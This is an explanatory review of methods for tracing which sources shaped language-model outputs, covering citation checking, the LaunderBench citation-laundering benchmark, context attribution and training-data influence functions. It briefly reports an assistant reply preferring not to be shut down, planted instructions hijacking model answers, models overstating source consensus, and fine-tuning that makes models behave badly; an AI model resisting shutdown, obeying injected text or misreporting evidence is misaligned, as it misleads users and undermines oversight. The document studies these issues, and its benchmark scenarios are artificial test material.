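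GPT-4o proposed the links, and eight graduate students spent about 510 hours checking and completing them for 5,199 sentences. The students often disagreed about the labels, with agreement between 0.49 and 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 11 models that Zhu and colleagues tested also had trouble with the labels and needed a search step to narrow down the candidate sentences before they could trace anything reliably.

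One of the examples is a summary of two news reports about womb transplants in Sweden. The summary mentions "mild rejection episodes", a phrase that appears in both reports, and the annotation links it to both. That is reasonable, because the annotators can see only that the texts match, not which report the writer was using. The links show support very precisely, but they do not identify causal sources.

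*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) works with claims instead of sentences. It breaks both the papers and the model's answer into separate claims and the evidence for them, then matches the two sets. The screen shows which claims in the answer have no support in the papers, and which claims in the papers the answer leaves out.

The team asked 26 researchers to edit text that a model had written, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary source citations. The researchers trusted the model significantly less with PaperTrail but did not change its text significantly more. They were short of time and found the screen cluttered, so a simpler design might work better.

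PaperTrail can match claims only to the papers loaded into it. If the first source of an idea is not among them, the idea will match a later paper and appear to be accounted for.

### When every page repeats the same guess

Neither TROVE nor PaperTrail deals with how the documents relate to one another. If five papers copied a figure from a sixth, the six together provide only one piece of evidence for it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point about literature reviews, where the independence of the evidence matters more than the number of citations.

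AI tools seem prone to overcounting. Of the 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, 84 do so only in passing, and Codex classed 79% of those as substantial discussions. In its synthesis, NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus" on one point, although it was instructed to claim consensus only where the sources demonstrated it.

Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested this weakness in *LaunderBench*. One scenario concerns the melting point of Karneth bronze, a fictional alloy. Four web pages that look like reference works give the figure as 924 °C and treat it as settled. Each cites only a fifth page, a blog by someone who melts scrap metal in a garage, never got a clean thermometer reading, and offers the figure as a hunch. GPT-4o-mini saw all five pages, with a note of which page cited which, and answered that the figure was well established. Jiao and colleagues call this citation laundering.

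The benchmark has 100 such scenarios in 20 subject areas, all about invented things so that models can't answer from memory. The weak origin might be a forum post, an unsourced wiki edit or a piece of satire. In some scenarios every page cites it directly; in others the pages form a chain; and in others two chains that look separate both lead back to it.

A model that expressed doubt about every claim would score perfectly on these scenarios, so Jiao and colleagues added 96 matched controls in which the same claim rests on at least two independent primary records. For Karneth bronze, these include a laboratory report and a certified entry in an alloy registry. The models had to answer the question and indicate how well established the answer was. Another model then judged whether each answer presented the claim as an established fact. On a sample of 72 answers, these judgments matched the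 majority of five human annotators every time.

The first two columns of figures below give the results for twelve models. The last two come from a second test, in which only the citation links varied. Each figure is the percentage of claims that the model called established.

| Model | Weak origin | Control | Links only: one origin | Links only: two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
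| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |

The rate of laundering ranged from 96% for GPT-4o-mini to 0% for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. In 79% of their mistaken answers, the six models with the highest rates gave the agreement of several sources as a reason for their confidence. When one of the pages carried an editor's note saying that the figure came from a single unsupported source, no model described more than 4% of the claims as established.

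A model could get a low score either by following the citations back to their origin or by noticing that the writer of one page admits to guessing. To separate these two possibilities, Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which every page has the same neutral style. The two versions in a pair differ only in two citation links, so that the pages lead back to one origin in the first version and to two independent origins in the second.

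Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers sharply. Haiku and Sonnet, which had done almost perfectly on the main test, called more than half of the single-origin claims established, so their earlier caution must have come mostly from the wording of the weak page. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested separately, also followed the links, calling 18% of the single-origin claims established and 99% of the others. Several of the stronger models can therefore follow the links, though doing well on ordinary examples doesn't prove that a model can.

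### Losing the doubt in a summary

A model can ignore the citation structure even when it is given explicitly. Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a graph of which page cited which for 30 of the scenarios, and it still called the claim established in 22. That number fell to 6 when they told the model which pages were the origins, and to 0 when they told it what type of source the claim rested on.

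A model can also doubt a claim's sourcing at one step and lose that doubt at the next. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly what kind of sourcing a claim had, it recognized the weak or circular sourcing in 97 of 100 cases. But when they had it write a short briefing on the pages and then answer the question from the briefing alone, 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established. That number fell to 3 when the researchers attached GPT-4o's own verdict on the sourcing to the briefing as a separate label.

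Labels from a better judge improved the results further. Claude Opus labelled all 100 weak-origin scenarios correctly. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, then wrote answers from Opus's briefings and labels. None of their 400 answers about weak claims called the claim established, and the models accepted all 384 controls.

The answering models followed wrong labels as closely as correct ones. When GPT-4.1-mini did the labelling, it labelled 41 of the weak claims as independently supported, and the four models repeated nearly all of those mistakes. Labelling therefore moves the problem to whichever model reads the pages first, but someone can at least check that model's labels.

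These results fit what Hirsch and colleagues found in AI-Q, where snippets from single pages were reliable and the combined notes were not. A deep-research report may go through several rounds of summary, and each round can lose the information that four of the sources depend on the fifth. But each briefing in the LaunderBench experiments covered only one claim, and a report with hundreds of claims would be harder to label.

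### Trusting a claim and crediting an idea

LaunderBench is about how far to trust a claim, not who deserves credit for it. The blogger with the garage furnace is a poor authority on Karneth bronze, but the blog is still the first source of the 924 °C figure. If the blogger had instead offered a mathematical conjecture that four textbooks repeated, a careful model would still warn that it rested on one person's hunch, even though a historian would give the blogger priority. The controls don't test priority either, because a model can accept two independent records without determining which came first.

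Five of the 100 scenarios concern credit for a theorem, constant or law. The six models with the highest rates of laundering called 93% of these claims established, compared with 43% of the claims about animal biology, but there are so few scenarios per subject that the difference may be due to chance. Even in these scenarios, the model only has to judge how good the evidence is for a statement such as "this person proved the theorem", and never has to work out which of two versions of an idea is older.

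Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 real cases in which a false or unsourced claim spread by copying. Some are about who invented something, such as a hoax that credited the electric toaster to a man called Alan MacMasters. Given only the copied pages, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 claims as established, and Claude Opus presented one. Opus often offered counter-evidence that was not on the pages, so its memory of these well-known cases probably helped it.

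In the invented scenarios, the model's input always showed which page cited which. Real pages often repeat a claim without linking to its source. Someone then has to infer the copying from publication dates and similar wording, and the wording doesn't help if a later author has rephrased the claim.

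## Measuring which supplied papers shaped an idea

When researchers control the context, they can use *context attribution* to test directly whether a paper influenced the model. They remove the paper and measure how much the model's predictions change. Checking a citation can show that a paper supports a sentence, but not that it influenced the model.

### Removing text and rescoring the answer

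The simplest version removes one paper at a time. Suppose a model has answered a question using eight papers. A researcher deletes the first paper and gives the model the question, the other seven papers and the answer it has already written. The researcher records the probability the model assigns to each successive word of that answer, and multiplies these to get the probability of the whole answer. If that probability is much lower than it was with all eight papers, the deleted paper mattered. The researcher then puts the paper back and repeats the test for each of the others.

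This takes one run per document, and scoring every sentence the same way would take one run per sentence. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) needs fewer runs. It makes a few dozen random versions of the context, each with about half of the sentences missing, and records how probable the original answer is under each version. It then fits a formula that predicts this probability, on a log-odds scale, by adding up a score for each sentence that is present. The fitting pushes most scores to zero, which works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 versions were enough to identify the two most important of the context's 98 sentences.

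These scores can reveal an influence that a check for support would miss. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no source supports the result, but the misread sentence should still get a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested outputs with a known cause. They planted instructions in the context that took over the model's answer, and ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. A paper that suggests one step of a research plan has a much subtler effect, so the method may do less well with ideas.

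### Scoring one paper's effect on an idea

In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) applied the one-at-a-time method to research ideas. They gave models eight papers on a machine learning topic, asked for a new idea, then removed each paper in turn. Every idea had four parts: a motivation, a core idea, an approach and a validation plan. They gave each paper a separate score for each part.

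They adapted their measure from one that Li, Chen and colleagues proposed in *Attributing Response to Context* (2025). At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every *token*, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The measure compares this whole list of probabilities, P, with the list Q that the model produces at the same point without the paper. The difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

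JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

M is the average of the two lists, and KL(P, M) measures how far P is from M. It is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the token's probability in P times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability in P to its probability in M.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "threshold" and "margin". Without the paper, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. With the paper, it gives "threshold" 0.9 and "margin" 0.1. The average list is (0.7, 0.3), so the two distances are:

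- 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087
- 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

Adding half of each gives about 0.10 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical lists to ln 2, or about 0.69, for lists with no token in common.

A paper's score for one part of an idea is the mean divergence over the n tokens in that part:

score = (1/n) × [JS(P₁, Q₁) + JS(P₂, Q₂) + … + JS(Pₙ, Qₙ)]

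If a part had five tokens and the paper affected only the word "threshold", the paper's score would be 0.02. Wang and colleagues then divide each paper's score by the total for all eight papers to get a percentage. They call the paper with the largest percentage the leading paper for that part.

The percentages add up to 100 even when none of the papers had much effect, so every part has a leading paper, including parts the model could have written without any of them. The divergence also ignores direction, so a paper that made "threshold" less likely would score as high as one that made it more likely by the same amount.

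Indirect influence can also go unmeasured, because the model can still see the text it has already written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, so removing the source of the birth year may hardly affect it. Similarly, once a model has described a method in the core idea, it may not need the paper in order to keep discussing that method in the approach.

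### Which papers led

In the full study, ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generated 45,000 ideas on 15 topics. The measure requires such models because it uses the complete list of probabilities at every token. For 7,500 ideas, the models received only the topic. For the rest, they also received the titles and abstracts of eight papers, which the researchers selected in one of five ways, such as by similarity to the topic or by number of citations.

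All the papers first appeared between January and July 2026, so the 2025 models used in the main comparison were unlikely to have been trained on them. This precaution matters because, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller found in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), removing a document tends to have less effect when the model has already learned its content.

The papers clearly affected the ideas as a group. Ideas that a model wrote from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas it wrote from the topic alone. When Wang and colleagues pooled ideas from different sets of papers, four of the five selection methods gave 10.2% to 18.1% more variety than the topic alone. This evidence compares ideas that the models wrote under different conditions, so it does not depend on rescoring old text. But the researchers measured variety by comparing numerical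 representations of the texts, so some of the difference may be in wording.

To study individual papers, they picked five of the topics at random and had each model write 20 ideas from each set of papers. One or two papers led all four parts in 79.3% of ideas, and a single paper led every part in 39.5%. If the leading paper for each part were random, one or two papers would lead all four parts in only about 10% of ideas.

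Two ideas from the same set of eight papers also had the same leading paper for a given part 38.7% to 43.2% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected if all eight were equally likely to lead. Groups of ideas with more varied sources for their core ideas were also more varied overall, with a correlation of 0.70, but the researchers have not tested whether deliberately changing the sources would produce more variety.

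Attribution can differ between the parts of an idea. For one idea, the model Gemma 4 had eight papers, including one on LangFlow, a system that generates text by gradually refining random noise, and one on TraceRouter, a method for blocking the pathways inside a model that carry harmful content. Gemma proposed using TraceRouter on systems like LangFlow. TraceRouter received 67.6% of the attribution for the core idea and 60.1% for the approach, while LangFlow received 52.4% for the motivation and 65.5% for the validation plan.

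A reader can check most of this against the texts. In the core idea, the techniques are described as "similar to TraceRouter", and the validation plan uses two measures of text quality that also appear in LangFlow's abstract. This example was fairly easy because the idea uses vocabulary from its sources and names one of them.

### The effect of being listed first

Scores also depend on the order of the papers. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the same eight papers, whichever one came first received between 21.7% and 34.5% of the attribution, depending on the model. An equal share would be 12.5%, and the position with the next-highest share received between 12.5% and 16.4%. Doubling the length of a paper's title and abstract was also associated with a 4.62-percentage-point increase in its share.

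Models may rely more on the first paper they are given. Another possibility is that deleting it could disturb the model's predictions whatever the paper is about, because the deletion changes how the list begins and moves everything after it. The shuffling experiment cannot separate these explanations. Replacing the first paper with irrelevant text of the same length, instead of deleting it, might help.

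All the ideas in a set came from the same list in the same order, so under either explanation the order probably accounts for some of the repetition among them. The 12.5% baseline doesn't include this effect, so it is somewhat too low.

### Checking the scores against people and self-reports

No one has an independent record of which papers a model used, so Wang and colleagues compared their scores with two imperfect substitutes. The first was a set of rankings by human raters, who ordered the eight papers by their connection to each part of an idea. The correlation between the scores and these rankings was 0.454, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation among the raters themselves was lower, at 0.360.

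Such low agreement limits how well any method could match the raters. They may have weighed different kinds of contribution, since one paper can supply the problem, another the method and a third the tests. They also judged how closely the papers resembled the ideas, and a paper can resemble an idea that the model took from elsewhere.

The second substitute was the model's *self-reported sources*. After writing an idea, the model had to name the papers it had drawn on for each part. Its answer included the top-scoring paper for 77.58% of the parts.

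That figure is high partly because a model can name several of the eight papers, and some papers come up for nearly every idea in a set. The researchers therefore replaced each report with the report for another idea from the same eight papers. The substitute still included the top-scoring paper 52.97% of the time. Only the difference, about 25 percentage points, shows that the reports contain information about the particular idea. When the models had to name their sources while writing, the figures were 71.89% for the original reports and 48.36% for the substitutes.

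Wang and colleagues do not treat the reports as proof of influence. A model could produce a fairly good report by looking for papers that resemble its finished text, as the human raters did.

In some cases the removal scores are more convincing than the model's report. GLM-4 proposed a way to make generative models' outputs agree across media such as images and text. Its approach relied on Indra representations, which describe each item by its relations to other items. *The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment*, one of the eight papers, describes this method and received 82.73% of the attribution for the approach. GLM-4 left it out of its report and named three papers on image generation and visual reasoning, which together received 10.25%. The title of GLM-4's idea contained the words "Indra Representation Hypothesis", so anyone with the list of papers could have caught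 the omission.

Other disagreements mean very little. For example, the model Nemotron 3 combined elements of two papers that received 36.73% and 36.63% of the attribution for its core idea. It named the second but not the first, and the comparison counted this as a miss.

### When two papers contain the same idea

Removing papers one at a time works badly when two of them make the same suggestion. Suppose two of the eight papers recommend the same threshold method, and either one is enough to raise the probability of the word "threshold" from 0.5 to 0.9:

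| Which of the two papers is in the context | Probability of "threshold" | Divergence from the full context |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.9 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The one-at-a-time method tests only the middle two rows, so both papers score zero. If a third paper slightly affects the wording and the rest have no effect, the third paper receives 100% of the attribution.

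Papers on the same topic often overlap, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not fully capture interactions among papers. How serious this problem is probably depends on how they chose the papers. One of their five methods groups similar papers and takes at most one from each group, which should reduce the problem, while another follows chains of papers that cite one another, which may make it worse.

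No one seems to have measured how often this happens with research ideas, but there is evidence that it happens with simple facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied long documents that state a fact more than once, for example in a chart and again in a sentence about it. They covered parts of the pages and checked whether four models could still answer questions correctly. When they covered only the place the benchmark listed as the source, the models still got 76% to 94% of their previously correct answers right, compared with 20% to 53% when they covered every copy they had found.

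Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers survived the first test and failed the second. In those cases, removing one passage would wrongly suggest that the answer did not depend on the fact. Each model had only 25 to 32 suitable questions, so the percentages are uncertain, but the effect appeared in all four models.

ContextCite does better in principle, because some of its random versions leave out both copies. In the threshold example, the word is likely whenever the first paper is present, and also in half of the versions where it is absent, because the second paper is there. Each paper therefore gets half of the pair's combined effect. Yuan and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they ran ContextCite. A passage with copies elsewhere received about a third of the usual score, while all the copies together received about as much as a single passage normally does. Splitting the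 credit also lowers each copy's rank, so anyone who looks only at the highest scores may miss the source. The best-ranked source passage came 13th on average when there were copies, and about third when there were none.

Researchers disagree about what score duplicates should get. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, want a repeated statement to add nothing, because otherwise repetition could make a claim look better supported than it is. In their example, someone asks the way to a café, is told to turn left, and then hears a second person repeat the advice. The researchers would credit the left turn mainly to the first person. But their formula scores each source by what it adds to all the others, and they show that two exact duplicates both get zero, so neither person would get any credit.

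Another option is to divide the credit equally between duplicates. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this by averaging what each source contributes over every order in which the sources could be added. Whichever duplicate is added first contributes everything and the other contributes nothing, so on average each gets half the credit. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defends equal treatment for a team of AI agents in which each agent has an identical clone. Removing one agent at a time fails in this case because its clone can always take over.

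Calculating Shapley values by removing sources usually takes many runs. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids this by scoring how well each source supports each key point of an answer and dividing the credit with an exact formula. This is much faster, but it measures support instead of influence, so it could give credit to a paper that the model never used.

One could also find the duplicates first and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues built a program that does this for facts. In three models, it closed 78% of the gap between covering one passage and covering every known copy. It found only about 55% of the pages with copies, and papers that describe the same idea in different words would probably be harder to match than repeated facts.

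Even a perfect search for duplicates would leave the causal source uncertain. Yuan and colleagues point out that if two passages state the same fact, covering one or both cannot show which one the model used. The test can show only that the answer depended on what the passages have in common.

### Why a leading paper may not be the first source

Wang and colleagues say that their scores do not establish "the scientific origins of ideas". Every paper they supplied dates from 2026, so the first source of any older idea could not have been among the eight.

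Gemma's proposal about LangFlow and TraceRouter, for example, relies on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking down a model's internal activity into separate features that people can interpret. Gemma quite likely got the suggestion from TraceRouter, which mentions sparse autoencoders in its abstract and was the leading paper for that part of the idea. But other researchers had developed the tool years before TraceRouter used it, and none of their original papers was on the list.

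## Tracing an output to the training data

A researcher can delete a paper from a model's context and rescore the answer within seconds. Running the same test on a training document would mean retraining the model without that document. Retraining would measure the document's effect exactly, but *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a study of image generators, notes that it takes too much computation to be practical for large modern models.

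*Training-data attribution* therefore usually estimates which training documents made a model more likely to produce an output. One approach searches the training data for text that matches the output. Another approximates how adding or removing a document would change the model. Both are applied after training, whereas a third approach labels the documents before training and teaches the model to name them. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between evidence that developers plant in advance and sources that researchers infer afterwards.

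### Matching the words

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer with all 3.2 billion training documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about four and a half seconds.

The tool is fast because it searches a list sorted in advance. The list contains every position in the training text, ordered by the text that starts there, much as a dictionary orders words. The entries next to the place where a phrase would fall share the longest opening with it, so the tool needs only one lookup for each starting point in the answer to find the longest matching run of words.

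OLMoTrace drops matches that lie inside longer ones and keeps the remaining ones whose words are least likely to occur together by chance. It fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found web pages with the same words. OLMo also used the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story, and the tool found that phrase in a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. In OLMo's answer to a competition mathematics problem, it matched the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 to an example in the training data.

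Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the output or as citations that support it. OLMo may have learned to calculate such numbers from thousands of other examples, and a web page can quote a sentence in order to deny it.

OLMoTrace also works less well on reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on programs after changing the names of variables and functions, which leaves the algorithm the same but interrupts a match at each new name. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the rival at ranking the true source. The two statements of Pythagoras's theorem quoted at the beginning would be even harder to match, because they share no three-word sequence.

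### Matching the meaning

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test to defeat word matching. Language models wrote 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and concepts that do not exist. The researchers added paraphrases of each article and "anti-documents", which keep the article's topic, names and much of its wording but remove or change the facts that answer the test questions.

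The researchers then trained nine small open models further on all this text, asked them questions, and tried to trace each answer to its article. A method succeeded if its first ten results included the article or a paraphrase of it.

A program that compared short sequences of words succeeded at most 0.1% of the time on the two models that Li and colleagues examined most closely. The best existing search method for each model and type of question, usually one that compares texts by meaning, averaged 37.3%. The researchers raised the average to 52.2% with a ranking program trained on answers with known sources, using the anti-documents as examples of wrong sources.

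Their program found the source for 77.2% of plain questions but only 17.7% of indirect ones, which approach the subject in a roundabout way or require several steps. The best existing methods found the source for 12.0% of the indirect questions. Requests for research ideas are probably more like the indirect questions.

Li and colleagues say a high rank is evidence of support, not a definitive causal claim. Their scoring also accepts any paraphrase of the right article, so a method doesn't have to identify which version the model learned the fact from.

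### Estimating the effect of a document

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate how a model would change if one document counted slightly more in its training. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights. The formula for the influence of a document z on an answer is:

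influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ is the list of all the model's weights.
- L(z, θ) is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text of z. Its gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
- f is the quantity to explain, such as the logarithm of the answer's probability, and ∇f gives the rate at which it rises with each weight. The raised T means that one multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds up the results.
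- H, the *Hessian*, describes how steeply the loss on the whole training set curves around the present weights. A large value for a weight means that moving it would make the model much worse at predicting the other documents. H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, so it reduces the effect of a document on such weights.

Adding one copy of z to a training set of N documents changes f by roughly the influence divided by N.

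Suppose a model has one weight and always gives that weight's value as the diameter of the moon in kilometers. Three training documents put the diameter at 3,470, 3,475 and 3,480 kilometers. If the loss for each document is half the squared difference between the weight and the document's figure, training moves the weight to the average, 3,475.

A fourth document gives the figure as 3,495. Its gradient is 3,475 − 3,495 = −20. Both H and ∇f equal 1, so the influence is 20, and dividing by 3, the number of original documents, gives a predicted rise of 6.7 kilometers. Retraining on all four documents would give an average of 3,480, a rise of 5. The estimate is too high because the formula is accurate only for small additions, and the new document makes up a quarter of the data. With 3,000 original documents, the prediction and the true change would agree to within a tenth of a percent.

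The Hessian matters when a model has more than one weight. Suppose it has two, and raising either of them would make an answer more likely at the same rate, so ∇f is (1, 1). Document A has the gradient (−2, 0) and document B has (0, −1). Without the Hessian, A would score 2 and B would score 1. But suppose that the other documents depend heavily on the first weight, so that H has the value 10 for it and 1 for the second weight. H⁻¹ then has the values 0.1 and 1:

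- Influence of A: −[1 × 0.1 × (−2) + 1 × 1 × 0] = 0.2
- Influence of B: −[1 × 0.1 × 0 + 1 × 1 × (−1)] = 1

Document A pushes harder, but on a weight that the rest of the data holds in place, so B has five times the influence.

A full Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For 52 billion weights, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which makes the matrix far too large to store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent. Within each layer, it approximates the curvature using two much smaller matrices, one for the signals that enter the layer and one for the gradients that flow back through it.

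The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers stop earlier. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with a related matrix that always has an inverse. The result estimates how the finished model would change if nudged towards z while its weights and predictions stayed close to their current values. This is narrower than estimating the effect of retraining the model from the start, and the researchers expect the method to miss large reorganizations during training.

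### From shared words to shared methods

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues found that the training passages with the most influence on an output were more abstractly related to it in larger models. One test used an AI assistant's reply that it would rather not be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but little else. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage was a scene in which a ship's computer called Hal asks its crew why they have to leave. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert.

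Even in the larger models, a passage had almost no influence if the words related to the answer came before the words related to the question. By that pattern, the sentence "Yang and Mills published the theory in 1954" would barely influence a model's answer to "Who published the theory?", even though the sentence contains the answer.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each of 5 million training documents influenced two models' answers, comparing 40 factual questions with 40 simple mathematics problems. The models, both made by Cohere, had 7 and 35 billion weights.

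For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematics problems, the answer almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents instead tended to show how to solve such problems, with formulas or computer code. A document that influenced the answer to one problem about the slope of a line usually influenced the answers to slope problems with different numbers.

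A procedure that stays the same when the numbers change counts as an idea here, so these results are encouraging. But each document had less influence on the mathematical outputs than on the factual ones, and the models drew on a broader set of documents for the mathematics. The evidence suggests that models learn a method from many texts, which makes it hard to name a source for it.

### The pages that state a fact and the pages that teach it

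Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample because ranking all the training data for a single question takes about as much computing as the main round of training. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a method that reduces the computing needed for later questions. TrackStar calculates the gradient of every training passage once, compresses it to 65,536 numbers and saves it. For each new question, it compares the question's gradient with the saved ones. For a model with 8 billion weights and 365 million training passages, the saved gradients filled 87 terabytes.

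Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 on about 5,400 facts. To test support, they recorded the position of each method's highest-ranked passage that stated the fact. A method got 1 point if that passage was at the top of its list, half a point if it was second, a third if it was third, and so on. BM25 averaged 0.687 and TrackStar averaged 0.338.

To test influence, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. They did this for the top ten passages from each method. The average increase was 2.11% with TrackStar's passages and 0.83% with BM25's. In a related experiment on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability more than the sentences that the dataset listed as stating the fact did.

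The passages suggest how this can happen. For the model's correct statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about another man named Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the first name. For the claim that the Munich Symphony Orchestra is German, the top passage was a record listing for a baroque orchestra from Amsterdam. Some passages were just noise, such as a podcast about comics retrieved for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

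These results show that supporting and causal sources can differ, but not by how much. One extra training step measures how much the finished model can still learn from a passage, which may be very little if it learned the fact from that passage long before. Chang and colleagues suspect that this explains some of their results for very common facts. They also found that the passages TrackStar chose stated the facts more often as models grew larger and trained for longer, so the difference between supporting and causal sources may be smaller in today's models.

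### Tests with known sources

An influence score is hard to check when nobody knows where the model learned something. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by teaching a model things they had made up. They did this by *fine-tuning* it, which means training a finished model further on a small set of texts. Some of the made-up things were functions that always return the same value, and others were rules for sorting objects, such as choosing a vehicle's queue based on whether it has stalled.

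The researchers varied the number of documents that taught each fact, each with different wording and examples, and measured what share of those documents each method recovered. TRAK, a well-known method, recovered about 90% with one document per function but less than 10% with fifty. EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents that imitated the format of the question, TRAK recovered almost nothing. None of the influence methods recovered more than 32% of the documents for the sorting rules.

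BM25 did well throughout because the invented names and the attributes in the rules were distinctive. Yu and colleagues consider this a weakness of their test, since real ideas rarely have a unique label.

They traced much of the failure to how the methods score a document. The evidence for a fact usually lies in a few words, but the methods average over the whole text. The methods also give little weight to words the model already predicts confidently. The usual gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. When the model has learned a fact well enough to give the key word a probability of 0.99, that word keeps only 1% of its weight, so a clear statement of a well-known fact can score close to zero.

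Yu and colleagues removed this factor and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. For one sorting rule, removing the factor alone moved a correct document from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12. Together, the two changes raised the recovered share by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. So faulty scoring caused part of the earlier failure. But the answers in the test were one token long, and a research idea may be hundreds of tokens long.

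Invented facts show how well a method works on fine-tuning data, but ordinary training data needs a different test. *STRIDE* (2026) uses 256 subsets of the training data and tests how well each method predicts the changes in a model's output from one subset to another. On models with up to 1.38 billion weights and 18.2 billion training tokens, its own method did better than every earlier method it tested. For the largest model, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.07 for one older method and 0.11 for another. Other methods were too slow to finish at that size, which is still small by current standards.

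The methods also disagree with one another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve of them on seven fine-tuned models. Some use gradients, some use the model's internal activity, and others compare texts by meaning or shared words. Methods of the same kind gave moderately similar rankings, but methods of different kinds agreed much less, and how much they agreed depended on the task. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the different kinds capture different notions of influence. Someone who wants to know which document influenced an answer therefore has to decide what "influenced" means before choosing a method.

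### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

An influence score is normally computed for one particular answer, so it tends to favor documents with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a pattern in the model's internal activity that represents a concept, such as "evil" or flattery. It keeps the influence formula but changes f to measure how strongly the pattern appears.

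They tested this by fine-tuning models on four datasets in which half the examples contained faults such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model, an AI judge rated the new model as less evil. Their method did better at this than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. A much simpler score that only measures how strongly each example activates the pattern was about twenty times faster and often did nearly as well as ordinary influence functions.

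This is closer to tracing an idea than any method that starts from a single sentence. But a personality trait is much broader than a scientific idea, and Kowal and colleagues worked with fine-tuning data, a far smaller set than the main training data. To trace the trapezoidal rule this way, someone would first have to find a pattern that represents the rule rather than calculus in general.

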